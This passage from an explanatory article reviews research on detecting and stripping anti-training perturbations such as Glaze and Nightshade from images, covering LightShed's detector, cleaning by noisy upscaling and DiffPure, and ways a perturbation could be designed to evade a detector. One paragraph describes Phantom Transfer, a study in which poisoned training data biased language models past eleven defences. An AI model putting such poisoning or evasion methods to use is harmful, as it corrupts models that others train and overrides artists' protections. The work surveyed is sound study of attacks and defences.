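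They then trained an autoencoder to recover $\delta$ from the perturbed image alone. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder rebuilds the whole picture, whereas LightShed's has to discard the picture and keep only the perturbation. If $g$ stands for LightShed's network, a simplified version of the training goal is

$$\min_g\ \big\|g(x') - \delta\big\|^2 + \big\|g(x)\big\|^2$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the perturbation, and the second rewards a blank output for a clean image. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that the actual training uses more elaborate loss terms.

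A network can learn this because the tools leave recognisable traces. Foerster explained in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* (2025) that the perturbation looks different on every image but comes from the same process. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes one such trace. Glaze and Nightshade concentrate their changes along the directions that already dominate the picture, such as those of its main edges and shading, whereas random noise has no preferred direction.

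When the trained network receives a new image, it produces an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. LightShed then calculates the Shannon entropy of this output, which measures how varied its values are:

$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the output's values that equal $v$. If every value is 0, the entropy is 0. If 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 1, it is 0.08. If four values appear equally often, it is 2. LightShed flags the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.07 by default. If the program uses base-2 logarithms, as in these examples, almost all of the output's values have to be the same for an image to pass.

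LightShed can also clean a flagged image by subtracting the estimated perturbation, which gives $x' - \hat\delta$. If its estimate for the pixel above is (7, −8, 2), the cleaned pixel is (201, 120, 61), very close to the original.

### Why high entropy means a perturbed image

Descriptions of LightShed call the perturbations low-entropy, while the program flags images whose output has high entropy. The two facts are consistent because "low" and "high" are relative to different things.

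A perturbation has lower entropy than a picture or random noise. Each colour value in an ordinary image file has 256 possible settings, which would give an entropy of 8 bits if all were equally common. Random noise at a budget of 8/255 has 17 equally common settings, which would give about 4.1 bits. A perturbation with less varied values might have an entropy of 2 bits. Its values also follow regular patterns across the image, which help the network learn the perturbation, though this formula does not measure them.

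The detector compares its output with a blank one. A clean image contains no perturbation to copy, so the output for it should have an entropy near 0. An entropy of 2 is therefore high for LightShed's output, even though it is low for a picture.

But a blank output does not prove that an image is clean, because the network may also leave the output blank when it fails to recognise a perturbation. The researchers told Fast Company Middle East that a perturbation would have to be far more random to block LightShed, and that this randomness could make the picture unrecognisable to people.

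*Interpreting Structured Perturbations* also examined activity inside LightShed's network, using nine pictures in four versions each: clean, Glazed, Nightshaded, and treated with both programs. The perturbed versions caused much stronger activity than the clean ones in the encoder's second layer and especially its third, mostly in a few channels. The fourth and fifth layers hardly responded. Deeper layers usually represent larger and more abstract features, so LightShed seems to depend mainly on medium-sized patterns and very little on what the picture shows.

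In the network's internal representation, all four versions of a picture fell in the same cluster, but the clean and perturbed versions were in different parts of it. A method that looks for distant outliers could easily miss such a small shift, whereas LightShed learns in training which small shifts matter.

### Results on Nightshade and other tools

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshaded images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Shan and colleagues' loss and caption filters had each caught only 47% and wrongly flagged 10% of clean images.

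At LightShed's recall, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000 Nightshaded images for 50 to reach the training set, compared with 500 if the detector caught 90%. This assumes the attacker uses Nightshade as the University of Chicago distributes it. LightShed might catch a much smaller share of the images if the attacker changed the perturbation.

The LightShed abstract also reports success against Glaze and other popular tools, and says a single model can recognise images from more than one of them. Neither the abstract nor the LightShed project page gives detection rates for these cases. The Nightshade result should not be assumed to apply to them, since *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* found LightShed far less reliable on Glaze. This matters because a small fine-tuning set of one artist's work is more likely to contain images treated with Glaze than with Nightshade.

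A single model for several tools would be useful, since a trainer rarely knows which tool an artist used. If the trainer ran a separate detector for each tool and flagged an image whenever any of them did, the false positives would add up. Ten detectors that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean images would together flag up to 1% of them.

The project page and the University of Cambridge press release call the 99.98% figure "accuracy", which normally means the share of all images, clean and perturbed, that a detector classifies correctly. If half the test images were clean, LightShed's accuracy would be 99.99%.

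The difference is tiny in such a test but large in a web collection. If 300 images in a million are poisoned, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.97% but a recall of zero. When poison is rare, recall and the false positive rate are much more informative than accuracy.

### How many false flags a perfect test allows

When a detector wrongly flags none of $n$ clean test images, the 95% confidence limit on its true false positive rate is about $3/n$, as noted earlier. The limit comes from the chance of such a perfect result. If the true rate is $f$ and the test images are independent, that chance is

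$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

The probability of a perfect result falls to 5% when $fn$ is about 3, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so a true rate $f$ above $3/n$ would rarely produce one.

The table applies this limit to a million images with 300 poisoned samples, and assumes that the detector finds practically all 300.

| Clean images in a test with no false positives | Highest plausible false positive rate | False flags per million images | Precision at that rate |
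|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 91% |

The abstract does not give the number of clean images in the LightShed test, but the recall of 99.98% implies that there were at least 4,000 Nightshaded images, unless the figure is an average over several runs. LightShed must have missed at least one Nightshaded image, and a single miss rounds to 99.98% only in a test with 4,000 or more of them.

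LightShed's training uses matched pairs of clean and perturbed images, and its test may have used them too. With no false positives in 4,000 clean images, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.075%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 750 images in a million, and its precision would be 29%.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, but they apply only to clean images like those in the test. A web collection also includes scanned watercolours on rough paper, old photographs with film grain, screenshots, and repeatedly compressed files. If LightShed misclassifies one of these textures as a perturbation, it may flag thousands of similar images, even if it did well on the test set. A trainer should therefore measure the false positive rate again on a large sample of the pictures they intend to use, if they can find enough that are known to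 be clean, such as those from before 2023.

Even if LightShed wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean images, 94% of clean sets of twenty would have no flags. LightShed examines each image separately, so it can flag all twenty if the artist perturbed every one.

### Why cleaning is harder than detection

Detecting a perturbation takes less precision than removing it. Suppose LightShed outputs (4, −4, 2) when the true perturbation is (8, −8, 3), recovering only about half its strength. The output is still far from blank, so the program flags the image. But subtracting that output from the image leaves about half the perturbation in place, which may be enough to harm fine-tuning.

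Pleimling and colleagues tested LightShed's cleaning step on Mist, using a trained model that the LightShed team had supplied. One of Pleimling's co-authors, Murtuza Jadliwala, also worked on LightShed. Pleimling's group perturbed photographs of cats with Mist, cleaned them with LightShed, and used them for textual inversion in groups of five. Participants compared the generated cats with ones from models trained on unperturbed photographs, and preferred the latter in more than 85% of comparisons, both for image quality and for how well the picture represented a cat. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed does not effectively remove Mist.

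This part of the study had only 15 participants, and they showed no significant preference between cats from clean photographs and cats from uncleaned Mist-treated photographs. Mist may have done little harm in this setting, in which case LightShed's subtraction could have caused some of the damage. The study did not measure how often LightShed detected Mist, so the poor cleaning result does not show that detection also fails.

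### Getting or rebuilding the detector

Most trainers cannot simply download LightShed. The project page offers the code by email request, for research only, and the *Lightshed Artifact* (2025) record restricts access to the files. These restrictions also make it hard for outsiders to check the reported figures.

A trainer with enough computing power could build a similar detector, since the tools that produce the training pairs are public. The main work would be to run each tool on thousands of varied pictures at several strengths, and to include enough difficult clean images that the network learns to return a blank output for them. The trainer should reserve some source pictures for testing only. Otherwise, the network could recognise a picture it had already seen and appear to detect perturbations better than it does.

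The reconstruction gap is much easier to try, because Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is public and needs no further training. A trainer could Glaze a few hundred clean pictures in the style of the suspect set and compare the gaps before and after. If the two ranges barely overlap, a simple threshold may be enough for that style. If they overlap a lot, a threshold probably won't be enough, but the trainer will have learned this without training a detector.

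## Whether detectors recognise unfamiliar or redesigned perturbations

LightShed learned from thousands of examples of Glaze and Nightshade perturbations. It might miss images perturbed by a program created after its training ended, or by a new version of Glaze designed to evade it. How likely this is depends on whether it detects features that harmful perturbations generally share or features specific to Glaze and Nightshade.

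### The pattern that Glaze and Nightshade leave

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Michael Martin, Garrick Chan and Kwan-Liu Ma used Fourier analysis to look for such a common property. Fourier analysis describes a picture as a sum of striped waves, each with a frequency (how fine the stripes are) and a direction. A picket fence contributes strong, fairly fine waves that run across the fence, while a soft shadow contributes mostly broad ones.

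The researchers converted each clean picture $b$ and its perturbed version $p$ to grey, measured the strength of every wave on a logarithmic scale, and subtracted one result from the other:

$$\Delta F = \log\big(1+|\mathcal{F}(p)|\big) - \log\big(1+|\mathcal{F}(b)|\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. A positive value means that the perturbation strengthened that wave.

In a clean 3D rendering of a hand, the strong spatial frequencies formed a star whose arms followed the main directions of the shading. Glaze's changes were concentrated along the same arms. Results were similar for renderings of a cube and a tent, and for Nightshade.

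According to Martin and colleagues, this explains why a network can easily detect changes that are hard to see. A faint stripe is hard to notice next to a strong edge that runs the same way, but the stripe's position is predictable from the picture, so a network can learn where to look for it.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers judged the alignment from images of the spectra and did not repeat the comparison with ordinary edits. Sharpening a photograph also adds energy mostly to waves that are already strong, so alignment alone may not distinguish a Glazed picture from a sharpened one. Their two summaries of the cube are also inconsistent, since the map of differences shows Glaze weakening the broadest waves while the averaged curve shows Glaze strengthening them.

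A second experiment gives even weaker evidence that perturbations follow the content of the picture. The researchers slid a black square over the clean picture and measured, at each position, how much the result differed from the perturbed version. On a scale from 0 to 1, blacking out a pixel of brightness 0.6 creates a difference of about 0.6, while a perturbation of 8/255 creates a difference of 0.03. The maps must therefore mostly show how bright each part of the picture is. On the cube, the maps for Glaze, Nightshade and the two together were nearly identical.

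### What LightShed did with masked noise

Martin and colleagues also ran unmodified LightShed, with its default entropy threshold of about 0.07, on six kinds of noise. Three came from the protection tools. The other three were Gaussian noise (random speckle) at its normal size and in two enlarged versions with coarser speckles.

| Noise | Flagged | Images flagged, out of 48 | Average entropy of LightShed's output |
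|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% | 48 | 2.460 |
| Nightshade | 93.8% | 45 | 1.271 |
| Gaussian | 77.1% | 37 | 2.418 |
| Glaze | 50.0% | 24 | 0.908 |
| Gaussian, enlarged 2 times | 41.7% | 20 | 0.164 |
| Gaussian, enlarged 4 times | 0% | 0 | 0.002 |

The rates for Glaze and Nightshade appear to come from the study's set of 288 test images, although the study presents them as results for pictures that had gone through the tools in the normal way. The set covered every combination of 6 masks, 6 kinds of noise and 8 strengths, so each kind of noise appeared in 48 images, and every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 48. The rates for the masks and the rates for the strengths both give a total of 174 flagged images. The study also included nine ordinary Glazed pictures, but these could not have given a rate of 50.0%, because nine is an odd number.

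The rates most likely come from images in which the researchers multiplied the noise by a mask and added it to one fixed picture. The masks weakened the noise. At the lowest strength, they let through about a tenth of it on average, and LightShed flagged only 31% of the images. The table therefore does not contradict the 99.98% that Foerster and colleagues report for ordinary Nightshade images, or their claim of success against Glaze.

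It also means that the 50% detection rate for Glaze is a poor guide to how well LightShed would detect whole Glazed paintings. The study also reports its Glaze results inconsistently. The text gives an average entropy of about 2.4 for Glaze noise and reports that LightShed detected nearly all of it, but the table gives 0.908 and 50%.

LightShed's perfect score on images treated with the two tools in sequence is more informative, because it achieved this even when the noise was masked and weakened. Artists who follow the University of Chicago's advice to apply both tools in that order may be producing the images that are easiest to find.

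The result for plain Gaussian noise is harder to fit with the Fourier findings. This noise does not follow the picture's edges, and LightShed was not trained to find it, yet LightShed flagged it more often than the Glaze noise. Martin and colleagues explain the 0% detection rate for the coarsest noise by saying it lies outside what LightShed learned, but the same should be true of the fine noise. Speckle size is a simpler explanation, since the rate fell from 77% to 42% to 0% as the speckles grew.

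If LightShed responds to fine speckle in general, it may detect perturbations from some tools it was not trained on, but it may also flag grainy photographs. The study gives no false positive rate for clean pictures. Given the 0% result, a tool maker might try building perturbations out of coarse blotches. However, the researchers did not train an image generator on any of this noise, so the study doesn't show whether a coarse pattern that escapes LightShed could also spoil fine-tuning.

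Stronger noise was easier to detect up to a point. LightShed flagged 72% of images at the middle strengths and 67% at the two highest, and the researchers suggest that very strong noise starts to look like artistic texture. But each strength had only 36 images, so the drop is a difference of two images.

### Attacks that a detector has not seen

According to the LightShed project page, the program identifies "known poisoning techniques". Foerster and colleagues claim that a single model can handle several techniques, which could mean that one model was trained on all of them or that it can recognise a tool missing from its training. A direct test would leave one tool out of training and measure recall on that tool's images, but no such test appears to have been published.

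Research on images perturbed to fool classifiers is encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery*, built a detector from the noise of one simple attack. They measured the average and spread of 1,000 noise samples and shifted both at random to generate many related kinds of noise. They added this noise to half of the clean training images, mainly in areas with fine detail, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart.

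The detector had an AUC of 98.6% to 99.4% on eight attacks it was not trained on. The AUC was 92% to 99% on five attacks that use generative networks, which produce more uneven noise.

These results depended on good guesses about what an unfamiliar attack would look like. One step in the forgery confined the noise to sharp outlines, because generative attacks tend to put their changes there. Without this step, the AUC for two attacks based on diffusion models fell to 52% and 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

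A trainer could try the same approach with protection tools by varying the strength, coarseness and direction of real Glaze perturbations, then training a detector on the results. The detector might then recognise the next version of Glaze, but it would probably do worse on a tool whose perturbations looked unlike any of the variations. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks on finished classifiers, so applying their method to protection tools is an extrapolation.

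### Designing a perturbation against a known detector

Perturbations from an unfamiliar tool may evade a detector by chance, and a tool maker who has studied the detector can design perturbations to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of attacks on classifiers, taken from seven papers, and all ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked.

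One of the ten was a separate network that sorted images into clean and perturbed. On pictures of handwritten digits, it detected 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's objective to fool both the classifier and the detector. Every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Keeping the details of a detector secret may not help much. Another of the ten detectors relied on random variation inside the classifier. Carlini and Wagner trained two such classifiers on different data and designed their attacks against one, and 90% of the attacks also worked on the other. The detector had seemed robust when it caught 60% of the attacks in their first attempt to evade it, but 98% evaded it after they rewrote the attack's objective.

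That episode is a reason for caution about the detector by Wang and colleagues. The detector still had an average AUC of 91% against their attacks that took it into account, but they tried only one way of combining the two goals, with equal weight on each. A better-designed attack might lower the AUC.

A detector with an AUC of 91% may also miss most perturbed images if it can wrongly flag only a few clean ones. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which Wang and colleagues do not give. If the scores of clean and perturbed images followed bell curves of equal width, recall at that rate would be about 83% for an AUC of 99%, but only about 33% for an AUC of 91%.

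The makers of Nightshade could use the same trick. If $g$ is a copy of LightShed's network, the new objective might be

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_a)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|g(x+\delta)\big\|^2 \quad \text{within the budget}$$

As before, $x_a$ is a picture of the unrelated concept and $\mathcal{E}$ is the generator's encoder. The new term favours changes that leave LightShed's output blank, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. A tool maker who could not get LightShed's code could train a similar network on their own tool's output. No published study appears to have tried this, so the idea that it would work is a guess based on the classifier results.

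Hiding a training perturbation from a detector could be harder than hiding an attack on a classifier. An attack on a classifier only has to push the image across the boundary between two classes, while a training perturbation has to move the latent a long way and keep its effect as the model's weights change, which leaves less of the perturbation budget for hiding. When Cao and colleagues put a very heavy weight on keeping Glazed images easy to rebuild, most of the protection disappeared. But protection tools usually have larger budgets. Wang and colleagues tested attacks at 4/255, while studies of protection tools often allow 12/255 or 16/255.

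### Poison without a perturbation

An attacker can also poison a dataset without altering the pixels. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack that changes which features appear together in the dataset.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 portraits has 250 people who smile and wear glasses, 250 who only smile, 250 who only wear glasses and 250 who do neither. An attacker swaps pictures until these groups number 350, 150, 150 and 350. The collection still has 500 smiles and 500 pairs of glasses, so counting each feature separately would not reveal the change. But the correlation between them has risen from 0 to 0.4, and a model trained on the collection may learn to associate glasses with smiling.

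Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators. The generated pictures showed the altered association, and their quality was about the same as before. If the attacker uses ordinary photographs for the swaps, LightShed has no perturbation to reconstruct. To detect the attack, a trainer would have to compare how often each pair of features occurs together with the normal rate for that pair, and 100 features make 4,950 pairs.

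Poison in text can be even harder to filter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poisoned training data to make language models favour a chosen politician, country or religion. None of the eleven defences that filtered or rewrote the data reliably stopped the attack, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked. This may not carry over to perturbed images. In the main experiments, another language model had written every answer in the dataset, so a slight bias could run through all of them without making any single answer suspicious. A Nightshade perturbation has to distort the latent of each image it is applied to, and a detector can look for that distortion in each file.

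### Who moves last

Trainers have an advantage over artists because they can choose a detector after the artist has perturbed and posted a picture. In 2023, the outlier detector that Shan and colleagues tried caught fewer than 53% of Glazed works. Any trainer who kept those files could scan them again with LightShed in 2025, and with newer detectors after that. An improved version of Glaze protects only the pictures that artists run through it after its release.

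If artists replace the files on their own websites, anyone who later downloads the pictures through a list of links will usually get the new version. But artists cannot change copies that other people have already saved.

A perturbation keeps working only if it escapes every detector built while copies of the picture are in circulation. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) makes a similar point about trainers who control a model's weights. It cites CAT, which retrains the autoencoder to handle protected images, as a sign that protections added by users offer limited guarantees.

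Nightshade is especially vulnerable to detection because its public version has barely changed since early 2024. A detector trained on version 1.0 images should work on most of the Nightshaded images now online. Glaze has had several releases, so a trainer who wants to find all Glazed images may need examples from each.

Trainers can use detectors developed after an image was perturbed, but this helps them much less against sabotage. An artist wants protection for years, while a saboteur may need to spoil only one training run. The saboteur can test images against the latest public detector, adjust them until it no longer flags them, and plant them shortly before someone collects the data. A better detector may find them a year later, but by then the trainer has released a damaged model. Retraining is a nuisance for someone with a LoRA and very expensive for a company that trained a large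 model from scratch.

### Protection tools from 2026

No protection tool from 2026 appears to come with a measurement of how well it resists detection. One of the newest is PDM, which Park, Kang and Ahn described in November 2026 in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. Their main tests measure how well it protects, how visible it is, how fast it runs and how well it survives cleaning.

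Some of their measurements are still relevant to detection. PDM is designed to push the error in the denoiser's noise estimate in one fixed direction for every image. The table shows how this objective affects faces when each image is optimised separately, the slower method that PDM was trained to imitate. The face score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face multiplied by their similarity to the real person, so a lower score means better protection.

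| Perturbation budget | Average size of the denoiser's error | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| 2/255 | 43.0 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 49.8 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 52.1 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 53.7 | 0.035 |

The training loss is the square of this error, so at 12/255 it is roughly 65% higher than for clean photographs. A filter based on loss might therefore find these images, depending on how much the loss varies among clean portraits, which the averages do not show. At 2/255 the error and the face score are both nearly normal, so the photographs have no protection.

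Park, Kang and Ahn also tried an objective that pulls the error towards an exact target. At 12/255 this reduced the error to 33.2, so a filter that flags only high losses would miss the images, but the face score was 0.360. A mixture of the two objectives might keep the error close to normal, but how well it would protect a face is unknown.

PDM's speed could also help people who build detectors. It perturbs an image in about one second on a consumer graphics card, so a trainer with access to it could make 10,000 pairs of clean and perturbed images in under three hours. Making the same number would take about 11 days with Anti-DreamBooth and more than six months with MetaCloak, at the speeds measured in the same study. Park, Kang and Ahn plan to release the code and the trained models.

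## Detecting perturbed images compared with treating every image the same way

A trainer whose detector fails to recognise a new tool will train on that tool's images without knowing it. One way to avoid this risk is uniform preprocessing, which means putting every image through the same treatment, such as heavy compression, without asking which ones are perturbed. If $D(x)$ is a detector's score for image $x$, $\tau$ is its threshold and $C$ is the cleaning step, the two policies are

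$$\text{selective: } x \mapsto \begin{cases} C(x) & \text{if } D(x) > \tau \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{uniform: } x \mapsto C(x)$$

A trainer with a detector can also drop the flagged images. Uniform preprocessing is applied to every image, so it cannot miss a perturbed one, but it changes the clean images too.

### Compression, noise, regeneration and upscaling

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and stores the finest waves only roughly or not at all. Perturbations tend to consist of fine waves. Styborski and colleagues compared perturbed images with their clean originals before and after strong compression (quality 25 out of 100). Before compression, most of the differences were near the positive or negative limit of the perturbation budget. Afterwards they formed a bell curve around zero, so the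 coordinated pattern had become closer to random error.

Added noise is even simpler. It covers the perturbation without removing it, and the trainer has to live with grainy training images.

Regeneration uses a diffusion model to redraw the image. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds noise to the image, as in training, and then has the model remove it. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail, which the model must then reconstruct. GrIDPure, a later variant, reduces how much must be reconstructed by adding and removing a little noise many times on overlapping tiles.

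Upscaling enlarges an image with a network that fills in new detail. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Robert Hönig and colleagues report that upscaling alone roughly preserves the perturbation. The creators of Glaze had tested compression followed by upscaling and found that Glaze's protection survived. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler magnifies compression marks, and replaced the compression with random noise, a method they call noisy upscaling. Stable Diffusion's upscaler was trained on noisy images and takes the noise level as an input, so it removes the added noise along with most of the perturbation.

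### Cleaning protected artworks

Hönig and colleagues tested these methods on Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and version 1.1.1 of Glaze. They used 18 images from each of ten artists, five historical and five living, and assumed the worst case for the trainer, in which every image is protected. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the images and generated pictures from ten prompts per artist.

Online workers then compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. If they preferred the picture from the model trained on protected images 50% of the time, the protection had made no difference, while a rate near 0% would mean it worked almost perfectly. The table averages the quality and style results over the ten artists.

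| Treatment before fine-tuning | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Added noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

Noisy upscaling came closest to 50%, and its median across artists was above 40% for all three tools. It worked about as well for living artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), which answers the Glaze team's complaint that earlier cleaning had succeeded only on painters the model already knew. IMPRESS++ gained little from the steps it adds to IMPRESS, which are adding noise to the images first, steering generation away from a learned "protected" style, and cleaning the output with DiffPure.

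When the judges could pick the best of the four methods' results for each prompt, the average rose to between 54% and 58%. This compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt, so it doesn't mean that cleaned images are better than clean ones.

The judges were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, though a few agreed that the methods had worked on their own styles. Results also varied a lot between artists. With noisy upscaling, one living artist's Glazed work reached 21%, while Alphonse Mucha's reached 54%.

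The most important missing test of uniform preprocessing is noisy upscaling on unprotected art. The gap between 44% and 50% could come from the remaining perturbation or from damage by the upscaler, and we cannot tell from these results which it is.

The University of Chicago researchers say that Glaze 2.1, their response to this attack, gives stronger protection than earlier versions. They first tested noisy upscaling with their own implementation, then added results from the attackers' code, which produced better images. Neither side has published a study of Glaze 2.1 with human judges as large as the original one.

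Kim and Woo (2024) provide some later evidence in *GLEAN*, which trains a small network to predict the perturbation in a Glazed picture and subtract it, much as LightShed does with the images it flags. The training pictures included some perturbed with Glaze 2.1. Twenty volunteers then chose among imitations based on original, Glazed and cleaned works by three historical artists. These received 41%, 16% and 43% of the choices respectively for Rembrandt, and 51%, 9% and 40% for Van Gogh.

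This kind of cleaner depends on knowing which tool perturbed the images, and making the training pairs can take a long time. Kim and Woo estimated that Glazing a large collection of human paintings would take four to seven months on one consumer graphics card, so they used 120,000 generated pictures instead. GLEAN changes unprotected pictures very little, but it sometimes removes wrinkles or paint texture along with the perturbation. Kim and Woo do not know whether cleaning unprotected art would harm imitation. They suggest that trainers try both the cleaned and original images or develop a detector for Glazed images.

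### Cleaning protected faces

The evidence on faces supports the same conclusion. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protected photographs with four methods, cleaned them, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth. The table shows how often a face detector found no face in the generated portraits of one person. With clean photographs, the figure was 13%.

| Protection | No cleaning | Two smoothing filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
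|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| SimAC | 100% | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| DisDiff | 87% | 17% | 23% | 13% |
| HF-ADB | 13% | 10% | 17% | 26% |

The filters are ordinary image-editing functions that blur flat areas and keep edges sharp, and they did about as well as the diffusion models. HF-ADB, which concentrates its changes in fine detail, was harder to remove, but it gave no protection even before removal. Each figure is based on about 30 pictures, so a single picture changes it by about three points. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for other people.

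Cleaning can lower image quality, though. With another prompt, portraits from a model fine-tuned on photographs protected by Anti-DreamBooth scored 37 on BRISQUE, an automatic measure on which higher scores mean worse quality. The score was 7 with clean photographs and 46 with protected photographs cleaned by GrIDPure. The faces were recognisable again after cleaning, but Chen and colleagues suggest that GrIDPure may have cleaned the photographs too much.

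A tool maker can design a perturbation against the cleaner, just as they can against a detector. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes AntiPure, which attacks the diffusion model that regenerates the images. AntiPure pushes that model to produce too much fine detail and makes it respond similarly at different noise levels. The regenerated image has slight errors, which fine-tuning amplifies.

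Yang and colleagues ran their tests on 50 people from a set of celebrity photographs, using four photographs of each person. The table shows how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones, and the Fréchet distance between generated and real pictures. A higher distance is worse. With untreated clean photographs, the resemblance score was 0.69 and the distance was 37.

| GrIDPure iterations | Anti-DreamBooth: similarity | Anti-DreamBooth: distance | AntiPure: similarity | AntiPure: distance |
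|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 125 | 0.64 | 54 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 85 | 0.63 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 81 | 0.61 | 69 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 77 | 0.60 | 78 |

More cleaning mostly improved results against Anti-DreamBooth but steadily worsened them against AntiPure. However, AntiPure had only modest success, since the generated faces still resemble the person at a similarity of 0.60. Yang and colleagues aim only for pictures that people can recognise as fake, and AntiPure needs access to the cleaning model.

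Yang and colleagues did not run GrIDPure on the unprotected photographs, so their comparison does not show how much it degrades them. After 40 iterations, photographs protected with Anti-DreamBooth still had twice the distance of unprotected ones. If most of this difference comes from GrIDPure rather than from the perturbation, a trainer who cleaned every photograph would degrade all the unprotected ones.

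### What the same treatment does to clean images

Styborski and colleagues did run that test. They fine-tuned models on photographs of objects, clean and perturbed, with and without each treatment, and measured how closely the generated objects resembled the real ones. They also tested their own method, Safe-Zone Training, which has three parts:

- compressing each image at JPEG quality 25
- training only at noise levels of 500 or above, on the scale that runs to 1,000
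- ignoring the loss outside the object and a narrow margin around it.

Only the compression changes the image. The other two parts change the training objective:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{t \ge 500,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\big(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big)\odot M\big\|_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the compressed image, and the mask $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Raising the lowest noise level avoids the range where most perturbations act. The mask helps because a perturbation covers the whole picture and draws learning towards the background.

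The table gives results for textual inversion on two models. The perturbed columns average results over six attacks, all computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first two columns cover 101 objects and the SDXL columns only ten, so small differences in the SDXL results may be due to chance. Regen and PDMPure are regeneration methods.

| Treatment | SD 1.5, clean | SD 1.5, perturbed | SDXL, clean | SDXL, perturbed |
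|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Regen | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Compression | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Noise levels of 600 and above | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Mask | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Treating clean images lowers their similarity score by anywhere from nothing to nearly half. The case for treating only perturbed images is clearest with PDMPure, which lowers the score of clean images from 0.46 to 0.25, leaving clean and perturbed images with about equally bad scores. Regen hardly affects clean images on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it doesn't help the perturbed ones either.

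On Stable Diffusion 1.5, compression lowers the score of clean images by 0.01 and recovers most of what the perturbed images had lost. On SDXL, it lowers the clean score from 0.35 to 0.22, whereas the perturbations had lowered it only to 0.33. Compressing every image as a precaution would therefore do far more harm on SDXL than the perturbations.

Milder compression may be safer, but it may achieve little. *StyleProtect* (2025) compares protections after compression at quality 75 and after a blur, scoring how well a model copied the style. Glaze scored 0.40 after compression and 0.38 after the blur, and Mist scored 0.20 and 0.22. If the blur's setting of 0.05 is in pixels, the blur would leave a picture practically unchanged, so the blurred images can roughly stand in for untreated ones, and the similar scores would mean that compression made almost no difference.

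The best argument for treating every image the same way is in the last three rows of the table. The mask and the restricted noise levels raised the scores for clean images on both models, probably because they keep the training focused on the object. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, full Safe-Zone Training on perturbed images matched ordinary training on clean ones. A trainer who wants to copy an object could therefore use Safe-Zone Training on every image without a detector.

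It is much less clear that this would work for an artist's style, which covers the whole picture and so leaves no object to mask. Yang and colleagues note that denoising at high noise levels determines a picture's structure, while denoising at low levels determines its texture. A model trained only at high levels might therefore learn a painter's compositions but miss the brushwork. This is a guess, since Styborski and colleagues tested objects, not styles.

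### A million images with 300 perturbed ones

Suppose again that 300 of a million images are perturbed, and that a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,267 images. The only processing times in these studies are for DiffPure. Chen and colleagues measured 4.33 seconds per image at its default strength on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. They also report 9.45 seconds at a weaker setting and 8.10 at a stronger one. Stronger cleaning takes more steps, so it is odd that the weaker setting was the slowest, and the default figure is only a rough guide.

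| | Clean every image | Clean only flagged images |
|---|---|---|
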